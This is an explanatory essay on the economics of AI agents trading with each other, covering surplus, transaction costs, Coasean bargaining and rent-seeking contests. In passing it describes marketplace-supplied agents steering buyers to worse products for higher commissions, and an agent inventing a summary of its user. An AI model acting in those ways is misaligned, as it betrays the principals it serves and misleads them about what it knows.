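# Whether AI agents trading with each other would create real value or only circular activity

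## What it means for AI systems to trade with each other

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, bargaining or paying, towards a goal someone has set. People and firms now use agents to shop, place adverts and buy data, and sometimes the other side of the deal uses an agent too. Trade between agents can make people better off, or it can just move money and messages around. Three invented cases illustrate the range.

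Someone wants to sell a used bicycle, and a student across town wants one. Each tells an AI assistant on their phone what they would accept. The two assistants find each other through a marketplace, swap a dozen offers in a couple of seconds and settle on $125. The student collects the bicycle that evening.

A language model writes a guide to adjusting bicycle brakes, a website publishes it, and a recommender system (the software that picks what each visitor sees first) ranks it near the top of a feed. A cyclist might read the guide and fix her brakes, or the only visitors might be other programs gathering text for more guides.

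A program repeatedly loads a web page on a server with no screen. Each time, software acting for a helmet maker bids for the page's advertising space, wins it and pays the publisher, even though no person sees the ad.

The bicycle deal looks worthwhile, and the helmet maker has wasted its money. The value of the brake guide depends on whether anyone reads it, which neither the model nor the recommender can settle.

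### Principals and surplus

An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. *Agent-to-agent trade* is a transaction in which AI agents act for both sides, so the bicycle sale qualifies, but an assistant filling in a shop's ordinary checkout form does not. Some people apply the idea of a principal much more broadly. In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab predicts that every fridge, car and baseball team will have an agent. But a fridge has no wellbeing, so any gain from its agent's dealings must go to whoever owns the fridge or eats from it.

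Economists call that gain *surplus*: what a trade adds to the wellbeing of its parties. It equals the buyer's valuation minus the seller's, less the cost of making the deal. Write *b* for the most the buyer would pay, *s* for the least the seller would take, *p* for the price and *c* for the cost of making the deal. The buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Add the two and the price drops out:

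surplus = *b* − *s* − *c*

Suppose the student would pay up to $150 and the owner would take anything over $100. The gap is $50 whatever price they agree on, and haggling from $110 up to $140 only changes how they split it.

The last term, *c*, is the *transaction cost*, the cost of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. If the time and effort spent on photographs, messages and buyers who never turn up costs the pair the equivalent of $60, trading the bicycle would leave them $10 worse off in total, so they don't trade. If two agents can do the same work for $2, the trade leaves the pair $48 better off. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to cut transaction costs substantially by researching products and checking prices on their own.

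The formula uses the principal's valuation, but nobody can spell out everything they want in advance, so an agent will sometimes pick something its principal would not have picked. If the student is very tall and the agent never asks about his height, the bicycle may be worth only $40 to him. The trade would then leave the two people $62 worse off together (40 − 100 − 2), even though both agents completed it without a problem. A completed payment is therefore weak evidence of a gain.

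### Chains with nobody in the middle

Trade between firms is trade between intermediaries. A bakery's purchasing manager has no personal use for two tonnes of flour, and the miller who sells it had no personal use for the grain. Most of the sales behind a loaf of bread are between parties who want the goods only to pass them on in altered form. If software replaced the purchasing manager, people would still eat the bread at the end of the chain, so trade does not become circular just because people no longer conduct it.

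Two ideas from national accounting help trace such chains. *Value added* is a producer's sales minus what it paid other producers for inputs it used up. A bakery's value added is what it earns from bread minus what it pays for flour, yeast and electricity. *Final demand* is spending by households, government and foreign buyers, plus investment in lasting assets. It excludes spending on inputs that are used up. A family buying a loaf adds to final demand, and so does a bakery buying an oven, because the oven lasts. A bakery's spending on flour doesn't count.

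Chains of agents can work the same way. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical robot that offers to pay a second robot nearby for the time and energy needed to do a task. Before accepting, the second robot pays a third agent, a program with a wider view of where the other robots are, to find out whether the price is fair. No person is involved in either payment, but if the task was to carry someone's shopping upstairs, both payments helped get it there.

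A more commercial version already exists as a demonstration. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a snack bar gives her agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script as well as the advertising space. Every one of those sellers could be another agent. Whether the $400 did any good depends on what happens at the far end, where a person either does or does not buy a snack bar they are glad to have. (It also saved the maker some hours of work, which is a gain whatever the adverts achieve.)

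### Three kinds of circular activity

If the length of the chain is a poor guide, we need another way to tell useful trade from circular trade. "Circular" covers at least three different problems, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

*Self-dealing* means payments or views where the same party controls both sides. For example, a seller of weather data might set up a hundred agents and have them buy its data with its own money, so that it climbs a marketplace's list of best-selling services. The payments are real, but all the money except the fees returns to the seller.

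Activity is circular when one party controls both sides of it. In the helmet advert example, the viewing is circular if the publisher also runs the program that opens the page, but the advertiser still spends real money. Advertisers call such views *invalid traffic*, meaning views or clicks that do not come from a person with a real interest. An agent sent by a real shopper is harder to classify, because it also loads pages but does so for an interested person. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported that such bots are less susceptible to adverts designed for humans, so the advertiser may get little for its money here too, even though there is no fraud.

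In *offsetting rivalry*, the parties are separate and honest, but they spend to win a fixed prize and their efforts cancel out. For example, two bicycle shops each pay for an agent that rewrites the shop's listings every hour to rank above the other in the same search results. The town buys as many bicycles as before, but both shops now have the added expense of an agent.

Spending on rewritten listings is useful if it increases the total gains from trade. If the listings start to include frame sizes, and more tall students end up on bicycles that fit, then some of the spending was useful. Real cases will often mix useful and wasted spending, which makes this harder to judge than ownership. Spending can also be wasted in the bicycle sale itself. Suppose buyer and seller each pay $15 for a stronger bargaining model instead of $1 for the basic one. If the two models are evenly matched, the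 price stays at $125 and the surplus falls from $48 to $20. Each side had a reason to upgrade, because it would have got a worse price if only the other side had upgraded.

*Closed production* is, so far, the most hypothetical of the three. It makes real goods, but only as inputs to more production. For example, automated mines supply metal to automated factories, which build more mining machines and more factories. Output rises every year, but no person ever uses any of it.

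This example should be judged by whether a person uses the result. Checking for common ownership would find nothing wrong, since a different company might own each mine, and checking whether output grows would not help either, because it does. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and human consumption falls to zero. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about how to design agent markets, discuss isolating such a market from the human economy so that a crash in one does not spread to the other. They conclude that complete isolation would make the agent market useless.

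This last test is hard to apply at any given moment, because closed production and ordinary investment can look the same. A factory that builds machine tools, for example, serves nobody this year but may serve many people in ten years. Final demand does not distinguish the two either, because it includes spending on lasting assets such as mining robots.

### What agents can buy and sell in late 2026

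Personal agents became a mass-market product only in the autumn of 2026. The best known are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which OpenAI announced in September as a rival to Muse (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that a year earlier the payments industry had expected agent commerce to grow out of technical protocols that take some skill to use. Personal agents made that expectation outdated.

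These agents can find a product, fill a cart and pay, though usually under close user control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint. OpenAI plans to let users delegate more over time, but some retailers ban agents from their sites.

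Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion. Many of the failures happened because the agents, as in the tall student's case, didn't ask a necessary question, such as whether the television had to work with games. Visa is helping to build payments for agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

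AI agents still account for little spending. Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times figures cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is roughly one two-thousandth of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days a year earlier. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), using data from the company's own network of merchants, put agent orders that week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Both figures can be right if agents placed almost no orders in 2025. Shoppers seem much more willing to take AI's advice than to let it buy for them. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

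Much of this is not yet trade between agents, because the shop's side is still a web page built for people. Forter found that 20% of agent orders during Black Friday week went through a commerce protocol, a standard way for software to place an order.

Trade between AI agents is easier to find outside consumer retail. In June the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents can hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Ripple Bets on Stripe and Tempo's Payment Standard*, lists paid data, rented computing power and queries to specialised models among the things agents buy in the middle of a job, and notes that most payment systems are still designed for a person clicking a checkout button.

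x402, an open protocol that began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets two programs agree on a form of payment, such as a card or a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to an ordinary currency). In July, Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe joined the foundation that now oversees it (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*). One attraction is very small payments, which processing costs used to make impractical. Roberts expects agents to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 cents or 75. The sale may well be worth making, but the haggling only decides which principal gets the 25-cent difference. A payment record will not show how much computing the haggling used, or whether one person owned both agents.

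### Three positions

There are three broad views of where trade between AI agents leads, and each could be right about a different market. One is that agents make it so easy to find partners and agree on terms that many worthwhile trades will happen for the first time, such as the sale of a bicycle that would otherwise have stayed in the shed. Another is that once everybody has an agent, the agents will mostly work against each other, leaving the people and firms they represent about where they started but with a computing bill to pay. The third is that automated firms could end up selling mainly to other automated firms, so that production grows while less and less of it reaches people.

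## The case that cheaper bargaining creates real gains

The bicycle that stays in the shed because selling it is too much trouble is an example of an old problem in economics. Ronald Coase, a British economist, came to it in his early twenties by asking why firms exist. If prices coordinate production so well, why do so many people follow a manager's directions instead of selling each task to the highest bidder? In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) answered that using prices has a cost, because people have to find out what the prices are, negotiate, and draw up a separate contract for each exchange. An employee signs one contract and then takes instructions within certain limits, which saves most of that work. On this account, a firm keeps taking on tasks until organising one more inside the firm costs as much as buying it outside.

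The same costs determine which trades happen at all. Coase (1991) explained in *The Institutional Structure of Production* that an exchange does not take place if making it would cost more than it is worth, and that the economy also loses the extra output that specialising would have made possible.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, bases the optimistic case for AI agents on cheaper bargaining. People now do most of the work of learning prices, haggling, writing contracts and checking that others keep to them, and agents might do all of it at very little cost. If so, many trades that were never worth the trouble would become worthwhile.

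### The bicycle calculation

Consider an older bicycle than the one the student bought, which the seller values at $40 and the buyer at $70. If finding each other and haggling costs each side $20 in time and effort, the seller needs at least $60 to avoid a loss, and the buyer can pay at most $50. No price works for both, so the trade does not happen.

If agents cut the cost to $1 each, any price between $41 and $69 leaves both people better off, and the surplus is

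70 − 40 − 2 = $28

As with the student's bicycle, the price only determines how the buyer and seller split the surplus. Each gains $14 at $55, while at $65 the seller gains $24 and the buyer gains $4.

How much the agents add depends on what would have happened without them. If finding and haggling had cost only $10 each, the sale would have gone ahead anyway with a surplus of $10, so the agents would add $18, all of it saved effort. If finding and haggling had cost $20 each, there would have been no sale and the agents would add the whole $28, but the payment record would be the same in both cases.

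Coase's theory of the firm makes payment records even harder to interpret. If a bakery stops doing its own bookkeeping and pays an outside agent to do it, a new transaction appears, but the bakery has the same books as before. The only gain is what it saves by switching. Agents could also lead firms to buy less from outside. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work, and AI agents need not have either problem. Cheap agents might therefore make very large firms easier to run.

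### Trades that people would not bother with

Shahidi and colleagues think the more important gains will come from things people would not otherwise have attempted. To get a sink fixed, an agent could work out what is wrong, find the part, choose a plumber and book the visit. Because this uses computing power rather than a person's time, the agent can keep several negotiations going at once and start them very early. Their example is bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

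Easier bargaining also makes it practical to sell things in smaller pieces. A reader who already knows most of a news story could buy only the part that is new to her for a few cents if neither she nor the newspaper had to think about the payment.

Agents could also improve matching between buyers and sellers. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, light, neighbours and much else, and may not be able to put it all into words. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent noticing that the buyer it represents keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and then searching for more of them.

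An agent with that much information could also use market designs that are too laborious for people. The best known is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market it works like this:

1. Each job seeker applies to their favourite employer.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest.
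3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and employers may drop someone they were keeping if a better applicant arrives.
4. The process ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

Deferred acceptance produces stable matches, meaning that no job seeker and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got. But it requires people to rank their options, and few people would want to rank 3,000 employers. An agent could do the ranking from a written description of what its principal wants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that deferred acceptance produced stable matches more often than free negotiation between agents did, which is some evidence that the design works for agents too. Some of the promised gain would therefore come from better market rules, and letting agents bargain freely would not be enough to produce it.

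More thorough checking by shoppers can even make a market worse. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models consumers who check a firm against a series of requirements before buying, as someone hiring a caterer might check the date, the menu and a guest's allergy. Later consumers learn from the results. In the model, reducing the time and effort the same checks take never hurts consumers in the long run. More thorough checks can hurt them if the platform records that a caterer failed but not which requirement it failed. A good caterer that fails some unusual requests will then look unreliable, and consumers will permanently stop considering it.

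The simulations had 15 firms and 5,000 consumers. When consumers could check everything in advance, an average of 13.3 firms were still in the running at the end if the platform recorded each check, and 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Consumers did about a fifth better with the fuller record. In the main simulation, more thorough checking helped consumers on average even with the less detailed record, so the harm is possible but not the normal outcome.

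### Paying for quiet

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, applies the argument to nuisances. He bases this on another article by Coase, from 1960, about harms such as smoke and noise.

Suppose a drummer values practising on Saturday evening at $30, and ten neighbours each value a quiet evening at $5, or $50 in total. If the law lets her drum, the neighbours can pay her $40 to stop, and everyone is better off. If the law gives the neighbours a right to quiet, she won't buy it from them, because they would want at least $50 and practising is worth only $30 to her. The evening is quiet in both cases, and the law only affects whether the neighbours have to pay for it.

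Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, if people are rational and bargaining is free, the outcome will be efficient whoever holds the rights at the start. For the outcome to be the *same* whoever holds them, further conditions must hold, including that people's wealth does not limit what they can bid. Coase called the theorem a stepping stone towards studying a world where bargaining has costs.

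In that world, ten neighbours do not hold a meeting to collect $4 each, but Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks their agents would collect the money for them. A personal agent might know that the person it represents can put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. A delivery truck's agent might find a charge for using a street where a child has asthma, and either pay it or take another route. Thousands of residents near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly and name one price for accepting more pollution.

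Krier concedes that somebody still has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and he leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if clean air matters a great deal to him. Krier accepts that courts have to enforce the deals, and that the state has to forbid some acts, such as releasing a pathogen, because no payment could make up for the harm.

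Krier is less convincing on holdouts. Suppose a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree to a new building, so any one of them can hold out for an inflated price. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone is paid at a common price. He argues that owners would do best to be honest, since overstating their minimum might prevent the deal and would not increase their payment.

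That can't be right for every owner. If all the owners must agree and all get the same payment, it has to match the highest minimum any of them entered, so the owner who entered that minimum can raise the price by overstating it. Krier's second safeguard is to tax people on the value they claim. That would discourage exaggeration, but an owner holding out for an inflated price has no reason to join a scheme that taxes him, so somebody would have to force him to join.

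### Why free haggling still loses some trades

Holdouts are one case of a wider problem, which is that people can gain by hiding what something is worth to them. The bicycle seller does not know that the buyer would pay $70. Suppose she thinks his limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $110, and she can name one final price. Her best choice is $75, which has a 50% chance of being accepted and gives her an average gain of $17.50, compared with about $11.80 if she asked for $55. But this buyer refuses, so the trade fails even though the bicycle is worth $30 more to him than to her and the haggling took almost no effort.

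Another bargaining procedure might save this particular sale, but no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if people act in their own interest, are free to walk away and get no outside subsidy. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the result applies when each side's valuation is private, the two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Faster software does not help, because each side still has reason to hide its valuation.

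Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best possible rules for a trade between two parties always capture at least half of the available gains. This limits the losses in a well-designed market, but two agents left to haggle may do worse. In tests for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

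Bargaining gets harder with more parties. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts an objection to Coase in which three or more parties never settle, because someone outside any agreement can always tempt a member away with a better offer. Coase replied that such examples had not changed his views. In *Coasean Keep-away*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show that bargaining costs can be high even when few people are involved and nothing stops them from talking.

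Cheaper bargaining would not solve some problems. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that each profit from automating, although they would all do better if they all held back. Even if negotiating cost nothing, an agreement to hold back would fail, because each firm would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it.

### Congestion, obfuscation and steering

Krier's essay helped inspire a live test, according to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*. In June 2026 the organisers of a month-long temporary village in California gave participants 239 personal agents, which looked for useful introductions and negotiated them with each other. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that participants told their agents 505 things they wanted, including selling a spare bottle of milk. The system identified 9,688 possible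 connections and showed people 572 of them, 147 of which led to chats.

For those accepted connections, the median negotiation between agents took 4.9 seconds. The median time from finding the match to both people accepting was 20 hours. One organiser described overflowing schedules and more promising conversations than anyone had time for. The agents also used up a shared pool of computing credits. The institute did not measure how many of the 147 conversations were worth having, or how many would have happened anyway in a village full of sociable people, so the trial is better evidence of how fast agents can negotiate than of how much value they create.

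Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion wherever messages become easy to send but still take effort to read. In the bicycle sale, suppose agents send the seller 50 enquiries and each costs her 40 cents to deal with. Her cost rises from $1 to $20, and the surplus falls from $28 to $9. The senders have no reason to stop, since they don't bear her cost. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research in which too many applications destroyed the benefits of a matching platform and limiting applications restored those benefits. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may charge for posting. A fee would make trading more expensive again, but it could still be better than too many enquiries, because somebody receives the fee, while the time spent reading useless enquiries is lost. An enquiry would also be a better sign of interest, since people would pay only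 when they were interested.

Sellers may also respond to better shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. A shop could advertise a cheap bicycle, then add fees for assembly, delivery and a compulsory service plan late in the purchase. The buyer's agent may work out the full price, but the cost of the computing reduces the surplus, and if the agent misses a fee, the buyer may buy a bicycle he would have turned down. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it mostly did not.

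An agent that steers a buyer to a worse product reduces the gains from trade. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by the marketplace a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes customers borrow at a bowling alley. It works smoothly with the marketplace's systems but may favour the marketplace's interests. Suppose it passes over the bicycle worth $70 to the buyer and picks one worth only $55, because that seller pays a higher commission. If the second seller also values their bicycle at $40, the surplus drops from $28 to $13. The commission is only a transfer, so the $15 loss comes from the worse match.

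Even a loyal agent can reveal too much. If it discloses that its principal would pay $70, the seller can charge $69. The trade still creates $28, but the seller gets all of it.

### When agents choose differently from their principals

The two welfare theorems give economists a reason to expect good results from markets. Under the first, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under the second, society can reach any such outcome through a market by first redistributing wealth. Lower transaction costs bring real markets closer to those the theorems describe. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may also move real markets further from them, because the theorems assume that buyers choose what they want.

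One agent's mistake, like the bicycle that was too small for the tall student, hurts mainly its own principal. If enough agents make mistakes, prices go wrong as well. Suppose 10,000 agents misjudge how much their principals care about having a light bicycle. If their errors are independent and go equally in both directions, they roughly cancel out, and the price of light bicycles barely moves. But if most of the agents run on the same model and it overrates lightness, the price rises and manufacturers make too many light bicycles. People who choose for themselves then pay for the agents' mistake too. (Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which agents' mistakes push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off, so the effect need not be harmful.)

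Errors particularly threaten the gains promised from detailed matching. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited population of other copies for the best partner. When many traits matter, even small errors in the copies make this search worse than meeting just two candidates in person and picking one. The result is theoretical and applies to cases with a great many traits, but agents are supposed to help most in those cases.

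Loyal agents can also prevent a deal by bargaining too hard. People often do better with a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and an AI agent can be made almost as stubborn as its user likes. Suppose the seller tells her agent to refuse anything under $60, and the buyer tells his to refuse anything over $50. Either instruction might win a better price from a softer opponent, but together they block the sale, as the $20 costs did before. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom".

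### What has to be true for the gains to be real

Agents need information about what their principals want. Simple trades require less of it, so the case for real gains is stronger for selling a used bicycle or reordering printer paper than for choosing a house. Asking principals helps, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where an AI interviewed each volunteer about goods, prices and negotiating style before trading began. But agents may also fill gaps with guesses. One early tester in the California village found that the agent had invented a summary of them, and the tester could not tell where the information had come from.

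To create real gains, the trades also have to be new or cheaper to make than before. In the example of the bicycle that would have sold anyway, each side spent $10 on the deal, leaving a surplus of $10. Agents at $1 each would raise the surplus to $28. But if each side spent $14 in an upgrade race like the one over the student's bicycle, the surplus would be $2, which is $8 less than when they haggled themselves.

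## The case that competing agents cancel each other out

The upgrade race over the bicycle is a small example of *rent-seeking*, which means spending to capture wealth that already exists. The American economist Gordon Tullock described the problem in 1967. At the time, economists measured the harm from a monopoly by the sales its higher prices prevented. The monopolist's extra profit on the remaining sales seemed harmless to society as a whole, because it only moved money from customers to the monopolist.

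Tullock pointed out that firms will spend money to become a monopolist, hiring lobbyists and lawyers who could have been doing something useful. Theft works the same way. The money a thief takes is only a transfer, but the thief's time and the householder's locks use up resources. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, note that in Tullock's original account people spend a dollar for every dollar they capture, so the entire monopoly profit becomes a loss to society.

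AI agents could do a lot of this kind of work. An agent that gets its principal the last table at a restaurant takes it from somebody else, whose agent may have tried just as hard, and the restaurant seats the same number of people either way.

### Information that helps only its owner

Agents spend much of their time finding things out. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the community.

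In Hirshleifer's example, restated in terms of the weather, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to either harvest in advance. A claim to one unit of good-weather corn costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit of bad-weather corn costs 0.5. Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He sells his 80 bad-weather claims, which he alone knows are worthless, for 40 units of corn today. He uses that corn to buy 133 more good-weather claims, which gives him 333 units next year.

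No extra corn has grown, so his gain comes entirely from the people who traded with him. If everyone had heard the forecast at once, prices would have moved immediately and each person would have kept their 200 units. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast.

A weather forecast is more useful if people can change what they plant. If the forecast is public, everyone switches to the crop that suits the weather. But a person who alone knows the forecast may keep investing in the wrong crop, because prices haven't changed and he can sell his claims to that crop before anyone else finds out.

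Disagreement about who will win makes the waste worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, even though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay for the race by himself, but several such owners would share the cost. Principals who each believe they have the cleverest agent are in much the same position.

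This does not make all research by agents wasteful. An agent that finds out a bicycle is too small for the student prevents a bad trade. One that learns a minute early that a concert is about to sell out, and buys tickets to resell, mostly moves money to its principal. (Automated share trading is the best-documented case of paying to be first.)

### Where effort goes when production gets easier

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that every society has people who are good at finding new ways to get rich, and that its rules determine whether they do it by making things. In ancient Rome, a respectable person could grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from industry or commerce. Baumol repeats a Roman story about a man who invented unbreakable glass and showed it to the emperor Tiberius, hoping for a reward. Tiberius had him beheaded in case the glass made gold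 worthless. The story may well be untrue, but none of the Romans who told it found it odd that the inventor went to the emperor instead of looking for an investor.

Baumol's modern examples include lawsuits that firms bring to hold back a competitor. He admits that his historical cases are suggestive and are not a formal test. Still, the argument carries over easily to AI agents, because an agent that can draft a contract can also draft a lawsuit, and its principal will ask for whichever pays better.

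Adair Turner, then chair of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, expected automation to shift more and more work into unproductive activities. *Capitalism in the age of robots* (Turner, 2018) starts with 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow the same amount of food. Half of the other 50 become criminals, and half become police who protect the farmers from the criminals. All 100 people are still busy, but the food supply has not grown.

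Turner's real-world examples include cyber criminals and the experts who defend against them, divorce lawyers, and tax accountants and the officials who check their work. He thinks most such jobs are partly useful and some are admirable, and he counts a good part of his own career among them.

Turner argued that automation, including AI, affects the two kinds of work differently. Better machines reduce the labour used in farming, because people want only so much food. But a divorce lawyer who can search old cases more cheaply may just search more of them, because the aim is to do better than the other side. Turner thought there might be no limit to the computing power lawyers would use this way.

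The cost of unlimited computing could still be limited, though, if computing keeps getting cheaper. Estimating how much rivals would waste requires a model.

### A contest for $100

Tullock published the standard model in 1980. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains it with two people, Alan and Bob, who buy lottery tickets. Each person's chance of winning is his share of the tickets sold, so every ticket Alan buys lowers Bob's chance.

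The two bicycle shops whose agents keep rewriting their listings are in a similar lottery. Suppose *n* shops compete for a day's online customers, who are worth a profit of *V* to whichever shop gets them. A rewrite costs *c*, and a shop's chance of winning equals its share of all the rewrites. If one shop buys *x* rewrites and its rivals buy *X* between them, it can expect to make

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *c* × *x*

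The shop should keep buying until one more rewrite adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs:

*V* × *X*/(*x* + *X*)² = *c*

The shops are identical, so each buys the same number. That makes *X* equal to (*n* − 1)*x*, and putting this into the equation gives

rewrites per shop = (*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*)

Multiplying by the cost *c* and the number of shops *n* gives

total spending = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*

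Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, gives the same formulas and proves that there is only one equilibrium, meaning one set of choices that no rival would want to change alone. For a prize of $100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

Two shops that pay $1 per rewrite buy 25 each. Each then has an even chance of winning, the same as if neither had bought any. Both would do better if they both stopped, but if only one stopped, the other could take the whole $100 with a single rewrite.

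### What cheaper agents change

The cost of a rewrite affects how many rewrites the shops buy, but not how much they spend in total. If agents cut the cost from $1 to 1 cent, each shop buys 2,500 rewrites instead of 25, and the two still spend $50 between them. Because both shops pay the same price, each shop's share of the rewrites equals its share of the spending, so they are in effect competing on dollars spent. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, get the same result in a more general model. They find that as long as each unit of effort costs the same as the last, the fraction of the prize that rivals spend does not depend on that cost.

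A hundredfold rise in what agents do is therefore compatible with no change at all in how much they waste.

This assumes that costs fall for everyone. If only one shop gets the cheap agent, Corchón's formulas for unequal rivals imply that it wins about 99% of the time and that each shop spends only about 98 cents. The other shop then has little reason to compete hard, but a very good reason to get the same agent. Once it does, the two shops again spend $50 in total. In this example the waste is greatest when the shops are evenly matched, so it could rise as good agents become widely available.

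Agents also make it easier to join a contest. Going from two rivals to ten raises spending on rewrites from $50 to $90. How much of that increase is a new loss depends on what kept the other eight out. If they had never thought of competing, society loses another $40. If joining used to take $25 worth of staff time, the original two shops were already using up $100, half on joining and half on rewrites. Once an agent cuts the cost of joining to $1, ten shops can spend $10 on joining and $90 on rewrites, for the same total of $100.

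Corchón applies similar reasoning to people who can either do productive work or enter a contest. They enter until competing pays no better than working. For a $100 prize, two people enter if productive work would pay them $25 each, and ten enter if it would pay only $1. This supports Turner's prediction, provided that automation reduces what people can earn from productive work and leaves the prizes unchanged.

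### Prizes, by-products and budgets

The formula is not a reliable forecast of actual spending. Lobbyists often spend far less than the policies they fight over are worth, which Dickson and colleagues discuss as the "Tullock paradox", while people in laboratory contests often spend more than the prize. Dickson and colleagues suggest that both could happen if people value each extra dollar of winnings less than the one before, since they would then fight hard over small prizes and less hard over large ones. An AI agent need not value money this way, but its principal might pass on the preference through instructions.

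The profit that rivals compete for can also shrink. Hadfield and Koh note that shopping agents could intensify competition between sellers by making search easier. If that cut the day's profit from $100 to $40, the two shops would waste $20 on rewrites instead of $50, and customers would keep the $60 that the shops no longer earned.

Effort can also make the prize bigger. Suppose each $1 rewrite attracts enough new customers to add 50 cents to the total profit, so each shop buys 50 rewrites instead of 25. Together they spend $100 and the prize grows to $150. That leaves them $50, the same as before, because the extra spending has used up all the extra profit. But if a rewrite cost less than 50 cents, each one would pay for itself, and the shops would have reason to keep buying them until further rewrites stopped attracting new customers.

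Some of the benefit may go to people outside the contest. Suppose each rewrite makes the listings slightly clearer, which is worth 2 cents to customers. If a rewrite costs $1, the two shops spend $50 and customers gain $1. If cheaper agents cut the cost to 1 cent, the shops still spend $50, but that buys 5,000 rewrites and customers gain $100, which is more than the shops spend.

This is far-fetched for bicycle listings, because nobody benefits from the five-thousandth version. It is more plausible for Turner's divorce lawyers. If both sides find the old cases that matter, the judge may reach a fairer decision, even though the extra research gives neither side an advantage.

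Limits on time or money can hold spending below the level the formula predicts. Each shop's owner might rewrite the listings by hand, using $1 worth of time per rewrite, and manage only ten in an evening. Both would like to do more, but they stop at a total of $20. Agents would remove that limit and spending would rise to $50, so in this case cheap agents increase the waste as well as the activity. The same could happen wherever people's patience used to be the main limit, as with job applications.

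By contrast, an agent with a budget of $10 cannot waste more than $10, however cheap its actions become. But if only one shop sets such a limit, it will lose customers to shops that don't.

### Charging for effort

Baumol thought it far easier to change what pays than to change what people want. In seventeenth-century England, Parliament restricted the Crown's power to grant monopolies, which may have pushed some people who had lived off them into farming and industry. When Baumol was writing, a Japanese firm that wanted to sue another under competition law first needed permission from a government commission, which rarely gave it.

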